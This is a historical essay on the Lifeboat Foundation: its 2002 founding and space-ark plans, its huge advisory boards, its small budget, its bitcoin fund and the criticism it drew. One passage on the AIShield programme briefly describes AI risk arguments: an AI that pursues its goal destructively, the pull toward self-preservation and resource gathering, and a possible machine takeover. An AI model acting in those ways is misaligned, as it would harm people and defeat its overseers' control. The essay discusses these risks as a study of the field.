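# The Lifeboat Foundation: its record and its influence on the study of existential risk

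## 2002 to 2007: the founding and the spread of an unfamiliar idea

The Lifeboat Foundation is a nonprofit organisation in Gardnerville, Nevada, whose stated purpose is to help humanity survive existential risks, dangers that could wipe out the species or permanently ruin its prospects. Eric Klien, an internet entrepreneur, founded it in 2002 and still runs it. It is best known for its advisory boards, which now list more than 3,000 people.

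### The concept and the circle it came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, gave the term its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this by sorting risks by scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal for its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal. The definition therefore excludes a world war with conventional weapons, because humanity could recover from it, but includes a future in which people live on but can never develop further. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and used "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" for the ways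 humanity might lose its potential without one. The related term "global catastrophic risk" covers harm on a world scale that may fall short of ending humanity, though definitions vary.

Bostrom wrote as a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Three of his four categories make sense only in light of that view, because they describe failures to reach a good "posthuman" future. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Other members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist. The Extropians expected a great deal from nanotechnology, genetic engineering and machine intelligence, so they had reason to think early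 about how these technologies could go wrong.

Few others were doing so in any general way. Bostrom remarked on "how little systematic work" there was. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace existential risk studies as a unified field to his paper. They write that concerned scientists had previously focused mostly on particular threats, above all nuclear war, through bodies such as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1945) and the Pugwash Conferences (1957). Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened only in 2005, with initial funding for a few people for three years.

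### From space arks to shields

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page places the founding in 2002, "in the aftermath of 9/11". Klien ran a web-hosting company at the time and had earlier tried to start an independent floating city in the Caribbean. His new project was a refuge in space. That idea, too, was already circulating. On 31 October 2001, Chen (2001) had sent the Extropians' mailing list a news story on whether fear of bioterrorism might help plans for a "21st-century Ark".

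Lifeboat's website was up by 18 February 2002, when Dickey (2002), another member of the list, posted its opening text and asked what people thought. According to this text, the foundation's goal was to save the human race from extinction, and by about 2020 new technologies would allow "one evil or simply clumsy person" to destroy all life on Earth. The leading example was gray goo, a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter. The foundation also listed engineered viruses, antimatter bombs, uncontrollable AI and accidents at particle accelerators. It put the odds of destruction at 25% from a laboratory accident, 25% from a malfunction in anti-terrorism systems and 50% from terrorism. These add up to 100%, which, read literally, means extinction was certain. The posted text gave no calculation for these figures.

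Klien described the remedy in more detail that summer in *The Lifeboat Foundation* (2002), an interview with the space enthusiasts' website Space N Stuff. He proposed a series of "Arks", each with 1,000 permanent residents and 500 visitors, the first to orbit 248 miles up. The timetable set aside the years to 2004 for educating the public about "coming dangers", and the years to 2018 for developing self-sustaining technology and launching a company to put the first colony in orbit. Colonies would make their own laws and might one day resettle the Earth. The plan depended on early nanotechnology to keep the stations in repair. Klien expected this technology to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which others would spend. In a second Space N Stuff interview, *Interview with Eric Klien, Part II* (2003), he explained that some passengers would win their places in a lottery, at a dollar or so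 a ticket, and could bring three companions.

The reception on the Extropians' list was mixed, and the objections were good. Yudkowsky (2002) replied within about an hour that he had wanted such "survival stations" for some years, but had concluded that they would cost an enormous amount for a small gain in the odds of survival. He signed as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with making advanced AI safe (Beard and Torres date its founding to 2005, which must be too late). Atkins (2002) argued that colonists would take the dangerous technologies with them, so a distant colony might outlast a nuclear war or an asteroid strike but not much else. Sandberg (2002) was friendlier. He pointed out that a colony and a defence against nanotechnology are different kinds of protection, and that having both is safer than having a more elaborate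 version of one. But he worried that nobody was yet willing to buy a place in a refuge, and that by the time enough people were frightened it would be almost too late to build one.

The Arks remained central to Lifeboat's mission for more than three years. In October 2005, when Klien sold his company to work on the foundation full time, its mission statement still included "an emphasis on self-contained space arks" (NHNE, *Ray Kurzweil Joins Lifeboat Foundation*, 2005). The computer scientist Aaronson, who declined a seat on the advisory board that month, described Lifeboat simply as an organisation that advocated building a space ark (*Missing the boat*, 2005).

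Within half a year, Lifeboat had reordered its priorities. The science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer quoted the new mission statement in *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006) when he joined the board. Lifeboat now wanted humanity to adopt genetics, nanotechnology and robotics safely on the way to the Singularity, the point at which many transhumanists expect machine intelligence to transform the world beyond prediction. It would help to speed up defences against viruses and hostile nanotechnology, and would support giving up a technology where that was feasible. Space colonies were a fallback "in case the other defensive strategies fail", although a 2007 essay by Klien suggests that they stayed central to his own thinking.

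The phrase "existential risk" does not occur in any of these statements, from 2002 to March 2006. It had appeared by August 2006, when KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) reported that the foundation had launched BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats and announced eleven more programmes, including an AntimatterShield. "Shields" were meant to prevent a danger and "preservers" to survive one. The announcement also offered bumper stickers promoting the inventor Ray Kurzweil for president in 2045. Philippe van Nedervelde, the foundation's chief evangelist, argued that governments and corporations thought only in the short term and that somebody had to fill the gap.

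The October 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* is a fair guide to how the remade organisation wished to appear. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but the article's opening lines match the mission statement in the Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* almost word for word. The article presents reducing extinction risk as the activity "with the most positive utility on the planet today" and supports this with a series of quotations. Bostrom gives the utilitarian argument, which he had summarised in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, asks whether people should not "proceed with great caution" if their technology might end in their own extinction. The physicist Stephen Hawking urges humanity to spread into space. The article also wrongly presents a sentence from the investor Warren Buffett as concern about human extinction, when it is about the extinction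 of an insurance company that fails to exclude nuclear, biological and chemical risks from its policies.

The article also describes Lifeboat's focus as risks that could "wipe out all life", which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. Lifeboat had adopted his term and his ethical argument, but applied them mostly to the existential risks it had focused on since 2002.

Two of the officers in the article later held senior posts at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At Lifeboat, Michael Anissimov, who wrote the transhumanist blog *Accelerating Future*, was fundraising director, and Michael Vassar was director of long-term strategy. Vassar announced his appointment as the institute's president in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), and held the post until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*. According to *Michael Anissimov*, by Anissimov,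 Grognor and PeerInfinity, Anissimov became the institute's media director and co-organised its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2009 to 2012.

In 2007 Lifeboat absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, a group that the journalist William E. Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro had founded to promote a "backup" of civilisation away from the Earth. They wanted a staffed archive on the Moon, from which survivors could repopulate the planet and restore its arts and sciences after a worldwide disaster. The merger was natural because both groups had started from the idea of a refuge. Lifeboat was not alone in promoting that idea, which Burrows and Shapiro had argued for in print in 1999, three years before Klien's website appeared.

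### Lifeboat as an early populariser

Lifeboat's early date and public audience support the case that it was an early populariser of existential risk. People were discussing its website about two weeks before 1 March 2002, the date on Bostrom's published paper, although Bostrom had finished a first version in 2001. The site was written for the general public, unlike most writing on the subject at the time, and public education was the first item on Klien's timetable. In February 2002, Du Pasquier (2002) defended the project on the Extropians' list and predicted that it would "raise consciousness" of the dangers and might even bring the Singularity Institute some donors.

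There are signs that this happened on a small scale. In July 2002 the site came up on MetaFilter, a popular discussion board, in the thread *Space Colony* (2002). Most of the comments were sceptical, and most were about whether people should live in space at all. But one reader quoted Lifeboat's sentence about gray goo and asked what the term meant, and another explained it. By early 2003 Klien was claiming press coverage in seven languages. The Oracle, an American student newspaper, ran a story on the Arks, *Group makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets*, which repeated passages from his first interview. These readers encountered a fear of terrorism and a plan to escape from it, but they would not have learned Bostrom's concept or the reasons for treating extinction as a separate kind of loss.

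From 2006 Lifeboat's message was closer to Bostrom's, and it spread mainly through blogs and other transhumanist outlets. Anissimov discussed the foundation's work in a radio interview, IEET's *Existential risks, AI, genetic engineering and space exploration* (2007). *The Lifeboat Viewpoint*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, disputed the view that existential risk should come before research on ageing, but credited the foundation with a part in organising against such threats. Lifeboat's own blog shared news of an article about human extinction in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The economics blog Econlib (2007) picked up one of Lifeboat's top-ten lists, but the list was of promising transhumanist technologies, such as cryonics and virtual reality, and so doesn't show that the foundation's message about risk had reached a wider audience.

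Much better-known people had already brought the warning to a wider audience. Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in 2000, and Lifeboat openly acknowledged its debt to him. When the foundation gave Joy and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas its annual Guardian Award, its *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* (2006) noted that both had been proposing solutions since 2000, two years before the foundation existed. Joy also advised on the design of the foundation's website. In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century*, which put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about one half. Beard and Torres think little of the number, but they credit the book with drawing public and scholarly attention. Lifeboat had no author as prominent as Rees on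 its staff, and it relied heavily on quoting prominent people.

The shared officers are the best argument that Lifeboat influenced the later field, but they show only that Lifeboat and the Singularity Institute drew on the same small group of people, not that Lifeboat brought anyone into it. According to Vassar's biography on Lifeboat's own site, he had been a transhumanist since the age of seven. By the summer of 2007 he was already raising a $200,000 challenge grant for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky and Sandberg had both thought about refuges before they saw Klien's. Dickey, who first posted the link, later helped to design the colony described in *Ark I* (Dickey, Doehring and Globus), so in that case Lifeboat gained a volunteer from the transhumanists. The Future of Humanity Institute's separate origin is well documented. According to Ough, Bostrom made his case to Oxford after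 hearing that the entrepreneur James Martin meant to fund research on the future there.

It is therefore easy to show that the Lifeboat Foundation was early, but harder to show that it influenced others. If it did, some people should recall first meeting the idea through Lifeboat. A clear example is a blogger who signs herself Jessica. In *Existential Risks & The Lifeboat Foundation* (2008), she wrote that she could not remember how she had come across the website, but was glad to find a "report" there on existential risks. Until then, her thinking about planetary defence had centred on alien invasion. She went through the report point by point, agreeing with its case for unilateral action by powerful states but doubting its enthusiasm for superintelligence. She thought the foundation "definitely worth watching".

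The report she was reading was almost certainly Bostrom's paper. Her summary includes his term "whimpers", his warning that good stories distort people's sense of what is likely, and his passing reference to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. She took the paper for Lifeboat's work and never mentioned him. Lifeboat did a service by putting it in front of a reader who might not have found it in a transhumanist journal, and there were probably others like her. But this is a single post from six years after the founding, and no leading figure in the later field seems to have described a similar experience.

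## 2006 to 2013: a growing advisory board and a small budget

By the time Jessica found its website in 2008, the Lifeboat Foundation consisted mainly of a list of advisers and a list of programmes. Both lists were growing quickly, but its income was not. Up to 2011, the foundation seems never to have taken in much more than $50,000 in a year.

### The advisory boards

The foundation's Scientific Advisory Board had 221 members in October 2006, according to Wikipedia. In January 2008 the Lifeboat Foundation (2008) announced its 500th member, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, and counted 27 "subboards" for different subjects. In August 2011 the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) welcomed the law professor John McGinnis as member number 1,500. It then had 38 subboards, on subjects from particle physics to space settlement. Over the next three months the boards grew by about one person a day, and the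 Lifeboat Foundation (2011) announced its 1,600th member, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram.

One outside estimate, from July 2010, is much lower. The charity journalist Cohen (2010) wrote in *Spies Like Us—Or Not* that the boards listed "well over 400" names. He had looked at them because the US had just arrested one of the advisers, a man living under the name Donald Heathfield, as a Russian agent. Cohen was judging by eye, and his figure must be too low unless many members had left since 2008.

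Klien invited people by email. Aaronson was "honored (and surprised)" to be asked, but declined because he thought gray goo was a small risk and less pressing than climate change or nuclear proliferation. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether a given precaution would make such an unlikely event more or less likely. Klien had evidently not checked first whether Aaronson shared the foundation's concerns.

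People who accepted joined one or more of the subboards and received a biography page on the website. The foundation's announcements mention neither pay nor set duties. The announcement about Wolfram has ten paragraphs on his career and none on what he would do for Lifeboat. Many of the subboards had mailing lists, and the foundation also set up a general list for all members. By the end of November 2025, the general list held only 40 conversations, and most of the recent ones were members announcing their own talks, books and conferences.

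A seat on the board was an easy honour for an academic to accept. The University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* reported that the foundation had invited Munthe, a professor of practical philosophy, as an expert on ethics. The announcement lists three other ethicists on the board, Peter Singer, Arthur Caplan and J.J.C. Smart, and ends with Lifeboat's mission statement, almost word for word. It doesn't describe what Munthe would do. Elon University's *Janna Anderson named to Lifeboat Foundation advisory board*, about a communications scholar who joined the Futurists board, follows the same pattern.

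Both sides gained from this and gave up little. Munthe appeared beside some of the best-known people in his subject, and Lifeboat could point to another professor when it invited the next person. The names clearly mattered to members. When Sawyer announced in 2006 that he was joining the Scientific Advisory Board, he began with his fellow board members, including "two -- count 'em, two -- Nobel Laureates", and only then explained what the foundation was for.

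The exchange also put the phrase "existential risks" on the websites of two universities, and probably others. This may be the boards' main contribution to spreading the idea. Hundreds of people who did not work on the subject must have read the mission statement, and some of them passed it on. But the statement doesn't define the term, so a reader in Gothenburg would have learned little more than that such risks existed and had something to do with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots.

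In its 2011 announcements, the foundation argued that most organisations' advisory boards are too small to do more than advise, whereas its own members had written reports, given money, organised events, made videos and joined the staff. The Lifeboat Foundation (2013) told readers that "the larger the board, the more we can accomplish" when it was recruiting for a New Money Systems Board that already had more than 100 members. Some members did do these things, but the foundation didn't say how many, and critics soon charged that the boards did nothing.

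Anyone could also become an ordinary member by paying a fee. The Lifeboat Foundation offered these members a free book, such as Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* or the American edition of Rees's *Our Final Century*, and gave those in the higher classes a film about Winston Churchill's warnings before the Second World War. "Executive Class" members and above could discuss the programmes with the advisers on a forum. According to the foundation's FAQ, members could also get $200,000 off a trip to the International Space Station.

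### Shields and preservers

The foundation had four programmes at first, 24 by January 2008 and 26 by August 2011. A programme was typically a report on the website in which board members described a danger and possible defences, with an invitation for readers to send suggestions. AlienShield, as Cohen described it, was a diplomatic protocol for a first meeting with extraterrestrials. SecurityPreserver was meant to give early warning of attacks with biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons. The foundation imagined its LifeShield Bunkers as refuges large enough for children to be born and go to school there.

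Many of the remedies in the Lifeboat Foundation's 26 programmes were other people's projects. Drawing attention to serious work elsewhere was sensible for a small charity. In its FAQ, the foundation backed a $100 billion programme against biological viruses, which Kurzweil, Joy and the Republican senator Bill Frist also supported. For asteroids, it supported Pan-STARRS, a $50 million telescope project led by its board member Nick Kaiser, and a plan by the B612 Foundation to shift an asteroid's orbit by 2015. It also supported the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on dismantling old Soviet weapons and the Singularity Institute's work on AI. Against antimatter bombs and accidents at particle accelerators, it could suggest only colonies in space.

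NanoShield came closest to original research. In their 2006 proposal, Vassar and Freitas described a network of sensors and defences that would act as an "immune system" against hostile nanotechnology. The foundation's FAQ warns that the owners of such a system might use it to oppress everybody else, and that a software bug or a hacker could make the shield itself destructive.

Nobody at Lifeboat could build this. When the foundation opened a fund for NanoShield in January 2008, van Nedervelde conceded that it would not soon pay for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" (utility fog is a hypothetical cloud of tiny robots that link together). Its immediate goal, according to the foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), was to pay for a study by Freitas on whether gray goo could work.

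Gray goo would require microscopic machines that could build diamond-like copies of themselves, atom by atom, at ordinary temperatures. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas explained why they might fail. His computer simulations suggested that the chemistry was extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, unwanted reactions might compete with several critical steps. Because each atom's placement depends on the atoms already in place, a single error could ruin the copy.

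A desktop factory could avoid the problem by refrigerating the space where it did this work. A microscopic replicator would have to work at the temperature of its surroundings, with no room to check every step or to run many production lines at once. Enough errors would stop it from reproducing. If Freitas was right, the world was already safer than Lifeboat had feared, and NanoShield's task would be easier. But the result would have applied only to diamond-based machines, not to "green goo", Lifeboat's name for a similar threat from engineered organisms.

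Freitas asked for $30,000 in three payments over two years, a total slightly higher than the foundation's average yearly contributions at the time. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation signs 500th member of scientific advisory board* (2008) reported that Lifeboat had earmarked funds for the study, but it is unclear whether Freitas finished it. The NanoShield proposal was still on the foundation's home page in January 2026, as version 0.90.2.13.

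AIShield has no comparable research project. The present text of *AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, dates from after 2013. It argues that the best defence against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI, a hypothetical machine with general intelligence that would benefit humanity, and it endorses MIRI's proposal for building one. Its discussion of unintended consequences is clear and sound. It explains that an AI with the goal of eradicating malaria might do so by eradicating all mammals, and that almost any goal would give a machine reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had already made these arguments familiar.

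The rest of the paper is much looser. Bach and colleagues suggest giving intelligent machines equal rights, so that the machines will be more inclined to do the same for humans, and improving the conditions of farm animals to set the machines an example. They call unintended consequences the most important danger, but write that the main focus should be on people who deliberately give an AI malevolent goals. The text seems to have been written by several people who never resolved their disagreements. It contains no experiment, design or budget. Bach and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to guard against a machine takeover, and write that "what we do know how to do is think and debate."

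*InternetShield*, a web page by Akman, Tallinn and Werbos, took a similar approach to cyberattacks. It sorted attacks into six types and invited suggestions for dealing with them. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later became one of the main funders of work on existential risk.

The journalist Ashlee Vance looked into the programmes for Bloomberg Businessweek in *Guardians of the Apocalypse* (December 2011) and found it "unclear how far along any of these projects is". That was a fair, perhaps generous, judgement of the two programmes above. In Vance's earlier article for the New York Times, *The Lifeboat Foundation: Battling Asteroids, Nanobots and A.I.* (July 2010), Sonia Arrison, a writer on the advisory board, described the foundation as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

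Arrison's description has some credibility because she was a member and not an opponent, but it leaves out the foundation's events. In November 2008, for example, the foundation joined the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in organising a day-long seminar on global catastrophic risks at the Computer History Museum in California. Still, most of what Lifeboat produced in these years was on its website, and it raised little money for anything else.

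### Income and spending

US charities report their income, spending and pay to the tax authority each year on Form 990. Cohen found from Lifeboat's returns that it had received only about $140,000 in gifts, grants and contributions from 2004 to 2008, an average of $28,000 a year. He remarked that its website nevertheless had "a professional look".

According to its return for 2010, the foundation received $36,000 in donations and paid $25,000 to independent contractors, $6,500 in rent and about $4,000 in miscellaneous costs. It ended the year with a small surplus and $10,000 in its savings account. It listed $4,000 of website design work and $600 of educational videos among its accomplishments. Klien reported working 60 hours a week without pay.

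In 2011 revenue rose to $50,200. Klien's reported pay was $29,800, nearly three-fifths of that, which left about $20,000 for everything else, including any research. His salary was modest, though, at less than $10 an hour if he was still working 60 hours a week.

The foundation's 2011 revenue came to about $33 for each of the 1,500 board members it had that August, or $31 for each of the 1,600 it had in November. Even if all of the revenue had come from board members, their average gift would have been only about that much. Since a few members gave generously, most must have given very little or nothing. The foundation had recruited well-known people in large numbers but had raised little money from them.

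Vance's Businessweek article gives a much higher total of over $500,000, raised from individuals and corporate matching programmes. Cohen's $140,000 and the amounts for 2010 and 2011 add up to about $226,000. Adding the budget of roughly $50,000 shown on the 2009 return would bring the eight-year total to about $276,000. Donations before 2004, unpaid pledges, or gifts of goods and services might explain some of the difference. The gap is not evidence of wrongdoing, because a running total in a magazine and the income on a tax return may include different things.

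According to the same article, most of the money went to "supporting conferences and publishing papers". The earlier returns show sizeable publishing costs, but the publications aren't named in them. The description fits 2010 less well, since the foundation spent only about $100 on printing that year.

### A fiction prize and a bitcoin fund

In 2013 the foundation presented a $1,000 award, Lifeboat to the Stars, at the Campbell Conference, a yearly science-fiction meeting at the University of Kansas. The award was for the best work of the previous two years that helped readers understand the benefits, means and difficulties of interstellar travel. This subject suited an organisation that had started with space arks and had several science-fiction writers among its advisers, but it had less to do with the nearer dangers that Lifeboat had put first since 2006.

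The other new venture that year brought in more money. In March the Lifeboat Foundation (2013) announced that it wanted most of its funding in "21st century money", meaning bitcoin and other currencies that no government backs. It said this was because the European Union and the International Monetary Fund had tried to take money from bank accounts, a reference to that month's bank rescue in Cyprus. Its bitcoin endowment was then worth almost $40,000, and Brian Cartmell, a donor on the New Money Systems Board, had promised to match the next 500 bitcoins that others gave.

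Two weeks later Neal Ungerleider reported in Fast Company's *Funding A Non-Profit With... Bitcoins?* that donations and pledges had reached $72,000. Bitcoin's price was climbing steeply that spring, which probably accounted for part of the increase. By September the total was close to $100,000, about twice the foundation's 2011 revenue. The Lifeboat Foundation's *World's first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013) credited this to a pledge of 500 bitcoins from Cartmell. It is unclear how much of the total the foundation held. Nonprofit Quarterly agreed that Lifeboat was apparently the first nonprofit with such a fund.

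The fund also attracted people, including Vitalik Buterin, who was on the New Money Systems Board and later created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. As a gift to bitcoin users, the foundation released a faster Windows version of a program that generates personalised bitcoin addresses. The foundation's own personalised address began with "1Lifeboat".

The connection with existential risk was thin. The foundation argued that a world like George Orwell's *1984* could give governments the power to create existential threats, and that cryptography might help prevent this. It planned to consider funding cryptography projects once other donors had matched Cartmell's 500 bitcoins. Until then it meant to save the money, hoping that bitcoin would keep rising in value and that other nonprofits would follow its example.

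## 2007 to 2015: the critics and the answers to them

Critics of the Lifeboat Foundation complained that its boards were lists of names with no work behind them, and that Klien showed poor judgement in whom he invited and what he wrote. Critics often made these complaints together, but the quality of a charity's advisers does not determine whether it does useful work.

### A list of names

The clearest case against the boards came from LessWrong, a discussion site built around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Many of its readers already cared about existential risk. A post there, *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network*, advertised a group for people who planned to give large parts of their incomes to nonprofits working on such risks. The post named the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Lifeboat. Frank Adamek, who published an announcement with the same title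 on 27 February 2011, probably wrote the post.

The Lifeboat Foundation had already publicised the network in *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010), a blog notice of 26 June. Members were to take fairly well-paid jobs and advise one another on their careers. The Foundation hoped that in time they would provide "a substantial fraction of funding" for the organisations they supported, so a place on the list could be worth money.

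One reader of the LessWrong post objected that people kept naming Lifeboat on such lists although it didn't seem to do anything useful. The reader asked what it did apart from collecting people on its boards and listing what they published. Another reader suggested that it was trying to raise the prestige of work on existential risk, and mentioned that some respected people sat on the boards.

The critics replied that such a list can grow by itself, without anyone on it having to give advice. In their account, inviting someone takes no effort, and neither does accepting. Each well-known name then makes the next invitation more attractive and gives donors a reason to trust the organisation.

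This convincingly explains how the boards grew, since both Sawyer and the University of Gothenburg had drawn attention to the names already on them. It explains the donations less well, because the foundation raised so little.

The suggestion about prestige was the best defence anyone offered. Existential risk still sounded like science fiction to many people, and a Nobel laureate's name beside the phrase might have made it easier to take seriously. The critics answered that Lifeboat had also attached itself to projects that were "simultaneously ridiculous and useless", which might please futurists but would not impress anyone else. Another LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, argues more generally, without mentioning Lifeboat, that speakers with little credibility make their listeners less willing to think about existential risk at all, even when what they say is true.

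Nobody measured either effect. But the names did not deter Wikipedia editors, who had nominated the article on Lifeboat for deletion twice by April 2013. The article's text from that month has a notice that Lifeboat might not be notable enough for an entry. It also says that the boards included 13 Nobel laureates, citing the foundation's own list, but an editor had marked this claim "verification failed".

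On LessWrong, the post's author sided with the critics. The author allowed that Lifeboat might do some good through prestige, but knew of nobody who suggested donating to it, and promised to update the network's front page. This affected only one small website, but its users intended to give money to reduce existential risk.

### What a working board would have left behind

An advisory board can be useful without publishing anything, so a shortage of papers doesn't prove the critics right. But advice usually leaves a record, such as questions to advisers, their comments on drafts, and occasionally a project dropped because a specialist objected. From 38 boards, one would expect at least a few dated reports or reviews in a board's own name.

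Lifeboat could show that its boards did some work, because NanoShield, AIShield and InternetShield all have named authors. But these three programmes have only eight authors between them. If all 26 programmes had three authors each, and nobody wrote more than one, 78 people would have written them, or about one in twenty of the members in August 2011. The general mailing list, with its 40 conversations, adds little evidence of activity, though the boards' own lists may have been busier.

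A better test is a project that would have benefited from a large and varied board. The Lifeboat Foundation's *X-Risks Network* announced that work had begun on a graph with three parts: a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others), a map of the arguments for and against each claim, and a system for tracking projects. The graph was meant for following progress in reducing existential risks and then working out where further effort would help most. The idea extended a proposal on LessWrong for better debating tools.

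This was a good plan. Biologists on the boards could have estimated the chance of an engineered pandemic, policy specialists could have judged how much a treaty would reduce it, and everyone else could have challenged the numbers. Even a rough version would have been much better than the unexplained percentages on the 2002 website. The foundation opened a mailing list for the project, but no finished graph seems to have appeared.

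Harry J. Bentham, a member of the Futurists Board, also criticized the foundation, writing on Beliefnet that it "hasn't actually produced any useful research" and was not as essential to the sciences as it claimed. That is a little hard on Freitas, who raised a worthwhile question about gray goo, though he wrote only a research proposal for Lifeboat. Bentham did not object to ideas that sounded like science fiction, and he did not resign, so it is hard to dismiss his verdict as hostility.

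He also thought the group useful to a limited extent, and through Lifeboat he had met "some very useful contacts", including the satirical novelist J. M. Porup. The boards may have been best at introducing people to one another. That is a real benefit that would leave little evidence, but it is much less than the foundation promised.

### The arrest of Donald Heathfield

Lifeboat received unwelcome publicity in June 2010, when Donald Heathfield, one of its advisers, was arrested as a Russian agent. According to his biography on the foundation's website, which Cohen quoted, he had invented "Future Map", a continuously updated picture of coming events that he could build for any organisation or country. The foundation had apparently deleted the page by the time Cohen wrote.

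Heathfield would have passed most checks, so his place among Lifeboat's advisers does not show that it failed to vet them. He had a master's degree from Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, where his class of 2000 included Felipe Calderón, later the president of Mexico. *Suspect in Spy Case Cultivated Friends* (2010) reports that classmates said he had not stood out at the time. The Moscow Times' *Returned Spies Look to Change Identities* gives his real name as Andrei Bezrukov and reports that the FBI had been watching his network for more than a decade. The FBI kept this secret, and Lifeboat, a charity with almost no staff, could hardly have discovered it. Heathfield had also tried to get Strategic Forecasting, a security think tank, to install software.

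The episode shows why a seat might appeal to someone collecting contacts. The seat came with a biography page among well-known names and no set duties. There is no sign that Heathfield learned anything confidential from Lifeboat or influenced its programmes, so the harm was to its image. The Boston Herald called the foundation "bizarre", and Cohen joked that Americans had little to fear from such spies until they needed the antimatter shield. Klien's invitation to Aaronson is better evidence than the Heathfield episode that Klien did little checking.

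### Pamela Geller and the "Trojan Horse" essay

Lifeboat could not claim to be unaware of the views of another adviser, the American blogger Pamela Geller, because they were public. The *Factsheet* on her from Georgetown University's Bridge Initiative describes her as one of the most prominent anti-Muslim activists in the United States. She led opposition in 2010 to the "Ground Zero Mosque", a planned Islamic centre in New York, and co-founded two organisations that the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism, classes as hate groups.

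Bentham wrote his post mainly to protest her seat. He said that he did not attack people for their personal politics and would not leave over this, but that he might have to call on Klien to remove her to protect the foundation's credibility. He also argued that people who see Islam as a threat to civilisation cannot help steer humanity away from disaster.

The second argument has some force, because preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war takes cooperation between countries, including Muslim ones. Her presence may also have put off scholars Lifeboat wanted. But nothing suggests that her views shaped any programme, and she was one of well over a thousand advisers. Her seat reflects on Klien's judgement, and it damaged the foundation's image more than its work.

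Klien had also written for Geller, whose blog, *Atlas Shrugs*, published his guest essay "Religion of Science" on 13 August 2007. He described faith in science as a religion that would soon be capable of "mass human sacrifice", because technology was advancing ever faster. He wrote that no extraterrestrial civilisation had so far survived this religion.

Klien drew on the Doomsday argument, developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. Its premise is that people should think of themselves as a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. A random person is unlikely to be among the very first, so the total number of humans is probably not vastly greater than the number already born. Klien concluded that Earth must have the most technologically advanced civilisation that humanity could know about. The Doomsday argument is controversial, and even if it is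 sound, it cannot show that science destroyed any other civilisation.

Klien ended the essay by calling for self-sustaining colonies "in space and elsewhere" and explaining how he meant to pay for them. He wrote that he had developed Lifeboat with a "Trojan Horse meme". Its mission statement began with a promise to encourage scientific advancements, which he described as a "coating" that would help him gather the resources to save "at least SOME people".

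In 2011 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore used this passage against the foundation in "The Lifeboat Foundation: A stealth attack on scientists?", an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which had organised a seminar with Lifeboat three years earlier. He called Lifeboat "spectacularly ineffectual", with a discussion list where a few people argued occasionally and boards where, as far as he could see, nothing happened. He said it was effective only at raising money and giving Klien a high profile. The foundation had received just $36,000 in donations the year before, so even this overstated its success at raising money.

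LessWrong readers were divided over the article. One distrusted it because Loosemore had called the Southern Poverty Law Center the "gold standard" for classifying hate groups. Another found it too well sourced to dismiss easily, but complained that the wording of LessWrong's link to it confused Klien with his foundation. A third pointed out that Klien was the foundation's founder and president. Several wondered whether Klien had written the damaging passage. Loosemore had linked to a stored copy of a web page, which one reader at first took for Klien's own blog and then realised was not. Another reader had found a 2007 article on Geller's blog in which Klien discussed the "Religion of Science" without mentioning Trojan horses, and asked whether Geller had altered Klien's text. Another asked why anyone would openly call their own plan a Trojan horse.

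The passage is very probably genuine, although these doubts were sensible. Wikipedia now quotes it from a copy of the essay that the Internet Archive made on 27 January 2008, so it was on Geller's blog within six months of publication and about three years before Loosemore's attack. The copy comes from her site, not Klien's, so she could have edited the essay before publishing it. But the plan in the passage is the one Klien had been promoting since 2002, and he does not seem to have disowned it. The article without the phrase may have been a different post or a shorter version.

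If Klien did write the essay, this is the one charge about his judgement that bears directly on the foundation's work. Academics had joined the boards and universities had reprinted the mission statement believing that its opening words were sincere, while Klien would have been telling a different audience that they were only presentation. The essay also raises the possibility that Lifeboat moved its space colonies down the list in 2006 partly because defensive technology was easier to promote.

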